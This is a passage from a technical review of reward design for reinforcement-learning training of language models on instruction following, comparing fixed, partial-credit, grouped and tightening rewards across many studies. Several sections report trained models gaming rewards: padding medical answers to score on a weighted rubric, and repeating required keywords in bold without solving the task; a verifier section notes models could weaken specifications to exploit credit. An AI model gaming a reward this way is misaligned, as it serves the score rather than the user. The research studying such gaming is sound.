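A tightening schedule has more settings than a fixed reward, and choosing them takes extra training runs. Those runs are worthwhile only if no fixed reward does as well, and in *Planner-R1* a fixed lenient reward beat the schedule for the smaller model. Other fixed methods improve on plain partial credit or make an all-or-nothing reward easier to learn from. Some change which prompts the policy sees, and others change how the criteria combine or what happens to failed responses. None of the experiments below included a tightening schedule, so they show how well a fixed reward can work but not whether it would beat a schedule.

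### Strict scoring on filtered prompts

From the first step of its instruction-following stage, *Rufus-Air* rewards only complete responses. The 106-billion-parameter model trains on 14,000 single instructions that code can check and 13,000 conversations in which a simulated user adds and revises requirements and tries to make the model fail. The average reward was still rising when the stage ended after 90 steps.

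| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (25 common constraint types) | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| IFBench (58 new constraint types) | 63.8 | 77.8 |
| AdvancedIF (complex instructions and conversations) | 45.5 | 62.9 |
| Multi-challenge (long conversations) | 31.1 | 55.8 |

Two filters prepare the prompts. One discards prompts that the policy passes in more than 80% of eight attempts. Training uses groups of 16, so a prompt with an 80% success rate still produces both passes and failures in 97% of groups, but that share drops to 56% at a success rate of 95% and to 15% at 99%. The other filter discards prompts that a stronger model fails four times in a row, which are probably impossible or have a faulty check. A prompt that the stronger model can solve stays in even if it is too hard for the policy. If the policy succeeds 1% of the time, 85% of that prompt's groups provide no training signal.

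Other stages of the recipe filter more strictly. For web research, the policy tried each question eight times. It never solved 15.5% of the questions and always solved 31.4%, so nearly half would have given no signal. The developers kept only the questions it solved one to three times. If these counts reflect the true success rates, between 88% and nearly 100% of groups of 16 attempts would give a signal. This filtering left about 2,200 of the 36,614 candidate questions for training.

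In the reasoning stage, the filter also runs during training. The system samples responses to four times as many prompts as it needs and keeps only groups of responses whose average reward is above 0 and no higher than 0.8. As the policy improves, prompts that it used to fail every time start to pass the filter, so training moves to harder prompts without planned stages. The scoring rule stays the same.

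Strict scoring in *Rufus-Air* began under favourable conditions. Before the instruction stage, the model had reached 57.8 on IFBench by imitating worked examples, then gone through reinforcement learning on reasoning and programming. Many prompts therefore produced complete responses from the first step. The developers report no run with partial credit, so the gain shows that strict scoring can work under these conditions, but not that it works better than the alternatives.

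In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much choosing prompts helps training. They trained six small models on mathematics and allowed every method the same number of generated tokens. At each step, a simple predictor estimated the policy's success rate on 24 candidate prompts. The policy then trained on the six prompts with estimated rates closest to one half, plus two others chosen at random.

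The filter raised accuracy by 1.7 points on one model and 0.8 on another, with no significant gain on the other four when they used the same range of problems. In nearly every setting, it raised the share of groups with mixed results by 8 to 19 points, but accuracy did not rise in the settings with the largest increases. The filter mostly helped when the policy was likely to fail the average candidate, because choosing prompts with a success rate near one half then meant choosing easier ones. DAPO's method lost 1.8 points because it used part of the budget to generate groups that it then discarded.

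Much of the benefit of filtering was faster learning. On one model, filtering's lead shrank from 1.9 points to 0.5 when training lasted twice as long, and doubling the learning rate without filtering gave the same accuracy as filtering. The share of groups that provide a learning signal is therefore only a rough guide to how much a policy will learn.

### When easy criteria make up for hard ones

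Filtering doesn't change the scoring rule, which can itself cause trouble when a rubric has many criteria. A weighted sum lets a response make up for a serious failure by meeting several easy criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studied this in medical advice. A policy trained on such a sum answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both criteria physicians had written for that case. One was that the answer shouldn't bury the referral to a doctor in text.

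The proposed remedy sorts the criteria into groups, and a group counts only if the response meets everything in it:

R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ,

where sₖ is 1 if all criteria in group k hold and 0 otherwise, and wₖ is the group's total weight. Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria, which the policy meets independently 90%, 90% and 5% of the time. Under a weighted sum, a small improvement on any of them is worth a third of the group's weight. In the group, an improvement counts only when the other two criteria also hold. Getting better at an easy criterion is then worth 4.5% of the group's weight, and getting better at the hard one is worth 81%.

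The experiments used Qwen3-4B and scored answers on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage measures how well answers meet detailed rubrics like those used in training. Appropriateness measures how well they meet separate criteria on which physicians agreed. A language model judged both, and each trained model's scores are averages over three runs.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
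| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit inside each | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| One group for everything | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall score for the original checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

The rewritten groups also include failures that void the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. Grouping the original criteria recovers about a third of the lost appropriateness, while halving the permitted length of answers recovers almost none. But strictness doesn't explain the improvement, because partial credit within groups works about as well as the all-or-nothing rule, and so does a single overall judgement. The better rewards all avoid scoring each criterion separately and adding up the results. Every version still leaves the model's answers far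 less appropriate than they were before training.

When everything is in one group, all the responses earn the same reward in about two thirds of the sampled sets, which may explain the lower coverage. A weighted sum also lowered appropriateness in science and dialogue, but raised it by 16 points in writing.

In a separate set of medical runs, appropriateness under the weighted sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and ended at 23.8 after 300. A schedule that started with this reward and tightened at step 100 would have to reverse most of that decline.

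### Criteria that depend on one another

Some criteria only make sense if others are met. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) score calls to software tools on this basis in *MATCH*. A call earns 0.4 for the right tool, another 0.3 if the parameter names are also right, and the last 0.3 if the values are right too. If each part were scored independently, a call to the wrong tool could earn credit for parameters that happened to match.

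They compared this reward with the additive one from *ToolRL* and with an all-or-nothing reward on the same model. When every run used all the training data, accuracy on the API-Bank test was 66.7% with dependent credit, 64.3% with the additive reward and 60.5% with the all-or-nothing reward. A task curriculum raised these figures to 72.2%, 65.3% and 64.8%. The first comparison better isolates the effect of the reward, because the curriculum uses the rewards to choose prompts, so runs with different rewards train on different data.

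On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, the full method reached 62.9%. Tool Zero, which combines its schedule with other additions, reached 63.5% starting from the same instruction-tuned model. The two projects used different training data and perhaps different versions of the test, but these scores show no obvious advantage for the schedule.

### Credit for near misses

*ScopeIF* also gives credit for coming close to a requirement, but limits how much that credit can add. If a response misses a requirement by a relative amount v, such as 2 words out of 50, its score for that requirement is e^(−3v). For n requirements, of which the response meets m, the total reward is

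R = (m + ḡ) / n,

where ḡ is the average score on the requirements it misses. Because ḡ is always below 1, meeting one more requirement always earns more than any amount of partial progress on the rest.

Suppose the boot shop now wants a description of exactly 50 words in five sentences, and a care guide of exactly 100 words in ten steps. The description's two requirements form one group, and the guide's two requirements form another.

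| Response | Description | Care guide | Plain average of scores | ScopeIF's rule | All-or-nothing groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 words, 5 sentences | 104 words, 11 steps | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0 |
| B | 50 words, 5 sentences | 60 words, 5 steps | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.5 |
| C | 52 words, 5 sentences | 104 words, 10 steps | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0 |

The plain average ranks A above B because A comes close on every requirement. The other two rules rank B above A because B meets two requirements and completes a group. B and C each meet two requirements, but the two rules rank them differently. ScopeIF's rule ranks C higher for its near misses, while the grouped rule gives C nothing because it completes neither group. ScopeIF's rule therefore stops near misses from outweighing full compliance, but it doesn't stop two easy requirements from outweighing a hard one. The right ranking depends on how the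 text will be used. A program that reads it may reject 52 words, but a customer would rather have A's care guide than B's.

The rule did well in training. The test below has 1,000 instructions, many with requirements that apply only to certain sentences or paragraphs. "All tests" is the average of twelve measures from this test and three others.

| Reward | 4B model, full success | 4B model, all tests | 8B model, full success | 8B model, all tests |
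|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 5.2% | 40.6 | 7.2% | 42.2 |
| All-or-nothing | 10.5% | 47.3 | 14.2% | 49.4 |
| Share of requirements met | 12.8% | 50.0 | 17.7% | 53.3 |
| Plain average with near misses | 14.1% | 51.6 | 16.0% | 53.5 |
| ScopeIF's rule | 15.3% | 52.8 | 19.6% | 55.2 |

Both models learned to write complete responses more often when given partial credit than when rewarded only for complete responses. Silent groups may explain the difference. If all prompts were equally hard, a success rate of 5.2% would put a complete response in only about 35% of groups of eight. The differences between the last three rows are smaller, and *ScopeIF* reports one score per setting, so the advantage of its rule over simpler partial credit is less certain.

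### Treating failures as successes at an easier task

A failed response can also serve as a good example for a different instruction. For example, a short boot description that begins with "Built" but sounds cold would fully satisfy a prompt that didn't ask for warmth. *Replay Failures as Successes* applies this idea by having the policy write six responses to each prompt and giving each an all-or-nothing reward. The method then picks two failures, deletes the unmet requirements from their instructions, and trains the policy on the same responses paired with the shortened instructions, with a reward of 1.

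The same description now fails under the full prompt and succeeds under the shortened one. The prompts differ only in the request for warmth, so the policy can learn which requirement it missed. Replay also avoids the ambiguous rewards of partial credit, because a description that is warm but is too long and opens with the wrong word becomes a full success at writing warmly.

The table shows the average rate of full success on seven tests of instruction following.

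| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| All-or-nothing reward | 50.7% | 57.5% | 65.9% |
| Partial credit | 51.4% | 58.3% | 66.6% |
| Replay of random failures | 53.2% | 60.9% | 68.0% |
| Replay of selected failures | 55.0% | 61.9% | 69.0% |

Replay beat partial credit by 2.4 to 3.6 points, and half or more of that gain remained when the method picked failures at random. The selection rule in the last row follows a schedule that favors high-entropy responses early on and increases the weight on the share of requirements met by 5% per step. However, every replayed response still earns 1, so the reward doesn't get stricter. Random selection removes both criteria at once, so the comparison doesn't show whether the growing weight matters.

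The policy can't learn a requirement from replay if no response meets it. If all six descriptions are cold, none of the shortened prompts includes the tone requirement, and the policy gets no example of how to write warmly.

### Partial credit that never ends

A reward can also keep partial credit throughout training and add a large bonus for complete success. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, did this for programs that come with a mathematical proof of correctness. Software called a program verifier checks each proof by breaking it into obligations, such as establishing that a loop preserves some property every time it runs. When a proof fails, the verifier lists the obligations it couldn't establish.

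The score of an honest attempt is

s = Σ w_c r_c / Σ w_c + 2 · [everything verified],

where r_c is the share of obligations of type c that the attempt establishes, w_c is the weight of that type, and the bracket is 1 for a complete proof and 0 otherwise. Suppose a task has four obligations about loops, with a weight of 1 for the type, and others about the program's final result and about whether it terminates, with weights of 0.5 and 0.25. An attempt that fails one loop obligation earns (0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25)/1.75, or 0.86. A complete proof earns 3, so fixing the last mistake more than triples the reward.

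Ma and colleagues fix the number of obligations before each attempt, because a model that could choose its own obligations could easily exploit partial credit. An attempt that weakens the specification scores below any honest attempt, and one that assumes what it should prove loses 3 points.

The most striking result comes from SWE-Proof, a benchmark based on changes to real Python projects. The model received a correct program and had to write the missing parts of its proof. Training raised a 35-billion-parameter model's success rate on the test tasks from 3.1% to 68.8%. Keeping partial credit throughout training evidently didn't stop the model from completing proofs. But Ma and colleagues did not try an all-or-nothing reward on this benchmark. If every task had a 3.1% success rate, about 22% of groups of eight attempts would contain a success, so that reward might also have worked, though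 more slowly.

They did make the comparison on DafnyBench, a collection of smaller programs. Code generation there means writing both the program and its proof.

| Reward | Completing a proof | Code generation |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| All-or-nothing | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Partial credit and bonus | 76.7% | 93.5% |

The two tasks started from almost the same success rate, but partial credit made little difference to one and a large difference to the other. In code generation, each run used a second model, trained with the same kind of reward, to help finish the proofs. This helper can't explain most of the gap, because partial credit reached 88.7% without it. A likelier explanation is that an average of 66% can include many tasks on which every attempt fails, and an all-or-nothing reward gives no training signal on those tasks. Ma and colleagues reported each run's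 best checkpoint on the test tasks, so all the trained scores are somewhat too high.

Singh and colleagues judged dense rewards much less favourably, but they studied a different kind, which gives credit to each part of a mathematical solution. To estimate how promising a partial solution is, the model continues it four times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. These continuations made up 91% of all generated text. The same number of tokens allowed 584 updates with ordinary GRPO but only 50 with the dense reward. The dense reward led by 1.5 points after equal numbers of updates, but trailed by 14.3 points at equal tokens and by 7.8 at equal training time.

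The two results are compatible. The list of failed obligations and a count of the requirements that a boot description meets both give the policy feedback on how far it got, without any extra writing. Rubric judges do add work, however, and a fair comparison should include it.

Partial credit can also magnify a judge's mistakes. In the web-research stage of *Rufus-Air*, a judge gives intermediate scores to partly correct answers. Dividing scores by their standard deviation enlarges small differences, so an erroneous lead of 0.1 can count as much as a real success. The developers trained two otherwise identical runs with and without the division. On held-out questions, the run without it scored between 55.8 and 64.8, and the run with it scored between 49.7 and 58.7.

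Singh and colleagues also tested a stricter verifier. Their usual verifier looked for the final answer in a marked box but accepted the last number in the text if there was no box. Under this lenient rule, the models gradually stopped using the box. A verifier that accepted only boxed answers prevented this from the start and did not lower accuracy. The models could already use the box, so the test doesn't cover requirements that a policy rarely meets. It suggests that when a policy already has a skill, starting with a lenient rule can cause the policy to lose that skill, and it may then have to relearn it.

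### Which reward suits which starting point

If a policy almost never succeeds fully, partial credit with a large reward for completion is the safest choice, and it worked best for the small model in *Planner-R1*. But partial credit can help only if responses differ in what they achieve. When no response meets the hard requirement, a developer has to supply easier prompts or worked examples first, as *Rufus-Air* did in its imitation stage.

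When a policy succeeds in perhaps 5% to 30% of responses, the evidence favours either replaying failures or giving partial credit that still prioritises full compliance. An all-or-nothing reward can work in this range but is less dependable. Shang and colleagues trained on pairs of IFBench constraints and found that the policy often learned neither constraint with an all-or-nothing reward, and sometimes learned only the easier one with partial credit. Replay might avoid this because it rewards the hard constraint even when a response meets nothing else, but nobody has tried it on those pairs.

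A policy that succeeds about half the time can usually learn from an all-or-nothing reward, as long as the prompts it always passes or always fails don't dominate training. That reward did best in *AdvancedIF*, where the model started at 51.4%. Tool use may be an exception, since the most detailed partial credit gave the best results for all three models in *ToolRL*. The DafnyBench result is another reason to look at the success rate on each prompt rather than rely on the average.

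A policy may move from the first of these conditions to the last during training, but a fixed reward partly adapts to this change without a schedule. Under GRPO, partial credit has the same effect as an all-or-nothing reward once the responses in a group differ only in whether they meet the last requirement. A schedule can help most when a policy has settled on a partial solution but still occasionally produces a complete response, and the other responses vary enough that partial credit keeps reinforcing incomplete ones.

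## Whether the gains reach unseen instruction types

Most results come from tests whose requirements resemble those in training, so they can't show whether the gains carry over to unseen constraint types. Some studies do find large gains on unseen types, but most of the clear examples come from training with fixed rewards.

### Three ways an instruction can be new

Suppose a policy has trained on writing boot descriptions with up to three requirements, each setting a word limit, the opening words or the tone. A new instruction can include a new type of requirement, such as starting each sentence with the next letter of the alphabet, or more requirements than before, such as ten of the familiar types. It can also set a new task, as when a customer asks the model, several messages into a conversation, to rewrite an earlier description.

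*Precision over Diversity* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *Instructions are all you need* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) describe five common tests, which differ in what they can measure.

| Test | Content | What can be new |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 25 constraint types that code can check | Usually nothing, since many projects train on the same types |
| IFBench | 58 other types that code can check | Constraint types |
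| FollowBench | Five levels, each adding one constraint | Number of constraints |
| Multi-IF | IFEval's types in three-turn conversations, in eight languages | Task |
| AgentIF | Tasks from 50 agent applications, with about 12 constraints each | Number of constraints and task |

The 58 constraint types that IFBench tests are unseen only if a project has kept them out of its training data.

### How variety in training affects IFBench scores

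Pyatkin and colleagues collected some of IFBench's constraints from users of language models and added others to cover basic skills such as counting, formatting and copying. One constraint requires a response to contain two statements for every question. The test has 300 prompts with one or two constraints each, and people checked that each constraint made sense for its prompt.

They also wrote 29 constraints for training, which cover some of the same skills as the test constraints but repeat none of them. They combined these with IFEval's 25 types and trained models using GRPO. The reward was a sum over the constraints a response met, and its formula stayed fixed, so it gave partial credit throughout training. The table shows accuracy in percent for an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model and a model trained from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B.

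| Test | Tülu, before | Tülu, after | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 87.8 |
| IFBench, overall | 25.5 | 44.6 | 53.7 |
| IFBench, counting | 45.3 | 53.1 | 67.7 |
| IFBench, format | 35.2 | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| IFBench, words | 7.0 | 48.1 | 67.0 |
| IFBench, sentences | 13.3 | 36.7 | 71.1 |

Training on one set of constraints can therefore greatly improve performance on another without any schedule, as it also did in *Rufus-Air*. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute part of Qwen's high score to its prompt format, which encouraged the model to reason before answering.

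Adding 5 to 25 of IFEval's constraint types to the 29 new training types improved IFEval scores but made less difference on IFBench. Another experiment left out one category of IFEval constraints at a time. IFEval accuracy hardly changed without the constraints on capital letters or format, but it fell more without those on length or keywords. Models therefore seem to learn some skills from practice on other constraints but to need direct practice for the rest.

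The range of values in the training prompts matters too. When training prompts set sentence limits between 20 and 40 and test prompts set limits between 1 and 20, the policy did worse than when both used the same range. A wider training range that included the test values worked as well as the matching range, and often better.

These experiments suggest that transfer depends heavily on which constraints the policy is trained on. A schedule that only makes the scoring stricter adds no new constraints. It could still improve performance on unseen instruction types by teaching the policy to check every requirement, but showing this would require a test like IFBench.

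IFBench scores have risen since 2025, when Claude 4 Sonnet and other leading models scored below 50%. In January 2026, Zeng and colleagues reported 68.7% for Gemini 3.0 Pro, 45.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 44.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Rufus-Air* reached 77.8% later that year, and newer versions have since replaced the Gemini and Claude models.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare, so comparisons within a paper are safer. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before further training, Pyatkin and colleagues report 31.3% on IFBench and Zeng and colleagues report 28.9%, while Mu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PARIF*, report 13.6%. The *PARIF* figure may reflect a problem with the test setup, because *PARIF* also reports 33.1% for the same model on IFEval, while the other two papers report over 70%.

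### From many constraints to few, and from few to many

Training on prompts with many constraints can improve performance on prompts with fewer. Pyatkin and colleagues got better results on IFEval and IFBench when training prompts had up to five or six constraints than when they had up to three, even though IFEval's prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench's at most two.

Zeng and colleagues found no such benefit. As they kept more of the original constraints in each training instruction, scores on IFEval and on CFBench, a broader test of realistic instructions, rose until about a quarter were kept, then fell slightly. Their all-or-nothing reward may explain the difference, because successes become rare under it as constraints are added.

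Transfer from few constraints to many looks weaker. In *Step-by-Step Mastery*, an early attempt to train models on increasingly long instructions, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a model first on instructions with one to three constraints, then on instructions with four or five. They used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses and needs no reward during training. After the first stage, the model did better than before training on FollowBench's first three levels but worse on levels four and five, a loss that the second stage reversed.

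The table compares the final Llama-3-8B-Instruct model with one trained by the same method without the curriculum, presumably on the same pairs in mixed order.

| Training | FollowBench, levels 1–3 | FollowBench, levels 4–5 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | 44.9 | 74.3 |
| Without curriculum | 58.8 | 44.6 | 78.4 |
| With curriculum | 59.9 | 46.8 | 78.5 |

The ordering helped most with long instructions and made almost no difference on IFEval. Only the prompts changed during training. No test was designed to exclude the constraint types in the training data, so the results concern the number of constraints and are weak evidence about new types.

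### From single messages to conversations

Pyatkin and colleagues tested transfer to a new task by splitting IFBench prompts into conversations. The user first makes a request without the constraint, the model answers, and the user then asks for a rewrite that meets it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on single messages, on such conversations, or on both.

| Training | IFBench, single message | IFBench, rewrite |
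|---|---|---|
| Single messages | 45.9% | 71.7% |
| Conversations | 34.7% | 68.6% |
| Both | 54.8% | 72.9% |

The model trained on single messages did slightly better at rewriting than the one trained on conversations, so practice on single messages seems to carry over well. The reverse was not true. But the comparison doesn't include the untrained model's rewriting score, so the size of the gain is unknown.

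Results on tasks less like the training data vary by model. In *Instructions are all you need*, training on single messages with one to five constraints raised one 8-billion-parameter model's score by 6.1 points on AgentIF and by 7.3 on MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations. A 7-billion-parameter model lost 0.3 points on AgentIF and gained 2.4 on MultiChallenge.

### Adding constraints one at a time

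*Instructions are all you need* splits an instruction with five constraints into five versions, the first with one constraint, the second with two, and so on. The policy trains on all the one-constraint versions first and the full instructions last.

Code checks constraints such as capital letters. For soft constraints, such as tone, the method trains a small classifier without human labels. It treats responses to an instruction that includes the constraint as meeting it, and responses to the same instruction without the constraint as failing it. The reward is the average score over all the constraints in the prompt. This formula stays the same throughout training, so the method is a task curriculum, like that of *Step-by-Step Mastery*.

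To test the curriculum, Ren and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, directly on instructions with multiple constraints. They reported results on five tests.

| Test | Untrained | Without curriculum | With curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 61.7 | 67.7 | 71.7 |
| CFBench | 36.0 | 40.0 | 42.0 |
| FollowBench | 41.7 | 45.5 | 49.1 |
| ComplexBench | 55.2 | 57.7 | 60.7 |
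| Collie | 25.2 | 25.1 | 27.0 |

They class the first three tests as similar to the training data and the last two as different from it. Training without the curriculum lowers the score most on IFEval, one of the similar tests, where the loss is 4.0 points. But the curriculum accounts for a larger share of the gain on the different tests. It provides between a third and a half of the gain on the first three tests, just over half on ComplexBench, and all of it on Collie, although the gain on Collie is less than two points.

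The comparison does not cover AgentIF or MultiChallenge, the tests with the newest tasks. *Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, adds a WritingBench result. Removing the curriculum lowered the score from 5.6 to 5.4, compared with 5.3 for the untrained model.

It is also uncertain how new the constraints in ComplexBench and Collie are. The training data include 23 types of constraint that code can check and 25 soft types, some as broad as "tone and emotion" or "word count". A different test can easily contain the same types with different wording. IFBench separates training and test constraints more cleanly because its constraints come from an explicit list.

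The curriculum includes short versions of each instruction, while the control trains only on instructions with several constraints, so the gain could come from the order of the prompts or just from including some easier ones. Training on all five versions in shuffled order would separate these explanations.

Ren and colleagues attribute the gain to sparser rewards in the control. However, the control probably doesn't have many groups of responses with identical rewards, which would provide no training signal. The reward is an average across constraints, and the classifier contributes a probability for each soft constraint, so two responses to a long instruction rarely earn the same reward. Ties are more likely when a prompt has a single constraint that is checked by code, and only the curriculum contains such prompts.

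### Instructions that become harder as the model improves

In *SEIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026), a second model writes the instructions and learns to make them harder. It starts with simple requests and adds constraints. Its reward is the share of constraints that the policy fails to meet, if a filter finds no contradiction in the instruction. The policy then trains on the new instructions and is rewarded for the share of constraints it meets. The two models take turns for three rounds. At the start of each round, copies of the latest policy become the filter and the judge.

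Over the three rounds, requirements about sentences and paragraphs become less common in the prompts, while those about formatting, roles and audiences become more common. The judge also changes, although the reward formula stays the same. Its verdicts agree with people's in 73–74% of cases in every round, which gives no sign that it becomes stricter.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the second row, the model that writes instructions receives no training, so the difficulty of its instructions stays about the same.

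| Training | IFEval | CFBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9 | 47.0 | 55.1 |
| Fixed difficulty | 75.9 | 48.0 | 56.1 |
| Full method, one round | 76.5 | 50.0 | 56.6 |
| Full method, three rounds | 78.6 | 51.0 | 59.0 |
| Three rounds, same judge and filter throughout | 76.8 | 50.0 | 57.1 |
| Three rounds, all-or-nothing reward | 76.0 | 49.0 | 57.2 |
| Three rounds, no filter | 75.4 | 45.0 | 54.9 |

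Raising instruction difficulty during training improved all three scores by about three points over keeping it fixed. Without the filter for contradictory instructions, the policy scored slightly worse than the untrained model on two tests, so raising difficulty is useful only if those instructions are removed.

Ren and colleagues did not test mixing the instructions from all three rounds and training on them in shuffled order, but they varied how long the policy trained in each round. The policy scored 59.0 on FollowBench after three passes through the first round's data and one through each of the others, and 56.7 when the last round got the three passes instead. The two versions tied on IFEval. Extra training on the last round's instructions, which were the hardest, therefore did no better than extra training on the first round's.

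The comparison with fixed difficulty doesn't include any tests built from unseen constraint types. The full method raised scores by 6.3 points on AgentIF and 2.9 on Multi-IF, so some of what the policy learned carried over to new tasks. Without scores for fixed difficulty on these tests, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from making the instructions harder.

### A schedule that does tighten

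*PARIF* comes closest to testing a tightening schedule on new constraint types. In its first stage, Mu and colleagues train on 16,000 instructions whose constraints code can check, and give partial credit. With m constraints, the reward is

r = C · (1/m) Σ λᵢsᵢ, with λᵢ = 1 − 0.3qᵢ.

Here sᵢ is 1 if the response meets constraint i and 0 otherwise, and qᵢ is the share of sampled responses that meet it. C is a separate score for whether the response is fluent and answers the original question. The weight λ gives somewhat more credit for constraints that the policy often fails.

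Suppose 90% of responses meet one constraint and 10% meet another. The constraints' weights are 0.73 and 0.97, so a good answer that meets only the easy constraint earns 43% of full marks, and one that meets only the hard constraint earns 57%. Plain partial credit would give each answer 50%.

In the second stage, the average becomes a product:

r = C · s₁ · s₂ · … · sₘ.

Both incomplete responses would now earn nothing. This meets the definition of tightening, but the prompts also change. The second stage uses 5,000 mathematics problems and 5,000 instructions with soft constraints, none of which come from the first stage. It also uses a modified version of GRPO that gives reasoning a higher reward when the final answer is a likely continuation of it.

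The table shows the share of IFBench prompts for which each model met every constraint.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.49% | 10.88% | 31.01% |
| First stage | 27.55% | 22.45% | 35.03% |
| Both stages | 26.19% | 24.49% | 39.12% |
| Both stages, ordinary GRPO | not tested | not tested | 40.48% |
| Second stage only | not tested | not tested | 33.33% |

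The largest model scored 5.8 points higher when trained in both stages than when trained in the second stage alone. The modified algorithm can't explain this lead, because ordinary GRPO did slightly better on this test. But the two-stage run also had more training, since the second-stage-only run didn't include the first stage's 16,000 instructions.

Extra training could account for most of the difference. The first stage alone raised the IFBench score by 4.0 points, and the second alone raised it by 2.3. Both stages together raised it by 8.1 points, compared with the 6.3 expected from adding the separate gains. The additional 1.8 points amount to about five of the 300 prompts, and sampling error on a single score is nearly 3 points.

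The strict stage added little in the other two models. The 7-billion-parameter model improved mostly during the lenient stage, and the smallest model lost 1.4 points afterwards. No run continued the lenient stage for as long as both stages combined, so the strict reward's contribution is unknown.

It is also unclear how many of IFBench's 58 constraints were unseen, because some may resemble the 108 constraint templates that Mu and colleagues trained on. To test the model on material very different from the training data, they chose CFBench and Multi-IF rather than IFBench. On CFBench, Qwen3-8B met every constraint in 66% of instructions before training and 67% after each stage. On the last turn of Multi-IF's conversations, the model's score rose from 71.8 to 74.6 and then to 76.4.

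To isolate the effect of strictness, researchers would need to train one model with a reward that gets stricter, one with the lenient starting reward throughout, and one with the strict final reward throughout, using the same prompts, algorithm and number of steps. They would then need to test all three on constraint types removed from training. None of the studies above does this. *SEIF* compares partial credit with an all-or-nothing reward, but both rewards stay fixed during training and the tests contain familiar types of constraint.

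### Accurate and detailed rewards as rival explanations

If scores on unseen constraints rise during a schedule, the schedule may not be the cause. Zeng and colleagues argue that transfer depends mainly on accurate rewards. They trained four models with a fixed all-or-nothing reward on constraints that code can check, on soft constraints scored by a model, or on a mixture. The table shows IFBench accuracy in percent.

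| Training constraints | Llama3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.7 | 28.9 | 24.5 | 33.7 |
| Checked by code | 25.9 | 31.6 | 25.2 | 35.7 |
| Soft | 24.8 | 27.9 | 27.2 | 31.0 |
| Mixture | 24.5 | 29.6 | 25.9 | 37.8 |

Constraints checked by code gave the best result for only two of the four models, and most of the differences are within sampling error. Averaged over five tests, these constraints worked about as well as the mixture, even though they made up only 22% of the mixture's data.

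Errors by the model that judged the soft constraints could explain why those constraints added so little. Of the responses that humans said broke a soft constraint, the model caught only 21% when it checked all constraints at once and 55% when it checked them one at a time. The code caught 81% of the responses that broke the constraints it checked. An all-or-nothing reward is much less strict in practice when it comes from a model that misses so many failures, because most incomplete responses can still earn full marks.

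Zeng and colleagues tested the effect of accuracy more directly by replacing some of the code's verdicts with automatic passes. Performance generally fell as the share of automatic passes grew, although a share of up to 10% did not reduce it.

Zeng and colleagues' own method trains on the mixture but removes prompts on which no response succeeds in a trial run, and allows at most one soft constraint per prompt. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's IFBench accuracy to 40.1%. Removing those prompts accounted for most of the gain, giving 38.1% on its own. They describe this step as removing noise, but it also removes silent groups, so the improvement may come from using more of the training on prompts that the policy can learn from.

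Other results suggest that detailed feedback can matter as much as accurate verdicts. *Instructions are all you need* trained the same small reasoning model with each of three reward systems. The agreement column shows how closely each system's rankings of responses to instructions with five constraints matched people's rankings, with 100 being perfect agreement.

| Reward | Agreement | IFEval | CFBench | FollowBench |
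|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large judge, all-or-nothing | 73.2 | 69.9 | 45.0 | 45.8 |
| Large judge, score for each constraint | 74.8 | 72.5 | 46.0 | 51.1 |
| Small classifier, score for each constraint | 61.2 | 71.7 | 42.0 | 49.1 |

With the large judge, scoring each constraint separately worked better than an all-or-nothing reward on all three tests. The small classifier agreed less with people than the large judge did, yet it beat the large judge's all-or-nothing reward on two of the three. These tests resemble the training data, so they can't establish what helps with unseen instruction types.

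Mehta and colleagues suggest in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* that dense criteria written by experts may explain why their small model improved on AdvancedIF, a test from another project, without stricter scoring. But a single run can't separate the effect of the criteria from that of partial credit or additional training.

### Meeting the constraints but neglecting the task

IFBench's code checks only the constraints, so a response can pass without answering the question. Pyatkin and colleagues give an example in which the task is to work out how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit. The response must also contain certain keywords, at least 972 words, and at least six highlighted sections. The trained model kept repeating the keywords in bold and never solved the problem.

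The example reflects a broader pattern. After training, the model met more constraints, but its responses got lower ratings when another language model rated them against the original requests, without the constraints.

To address this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a general measure of response quality to the reward. A response that met some of the constraints earned an extra point if its quality was above a threshold and lost half a point if it wasn't. The table shows results for the Tülu model. AlpacaEval 2 measures the quality of answers to ordinary requests.

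| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraints only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Constraints and quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

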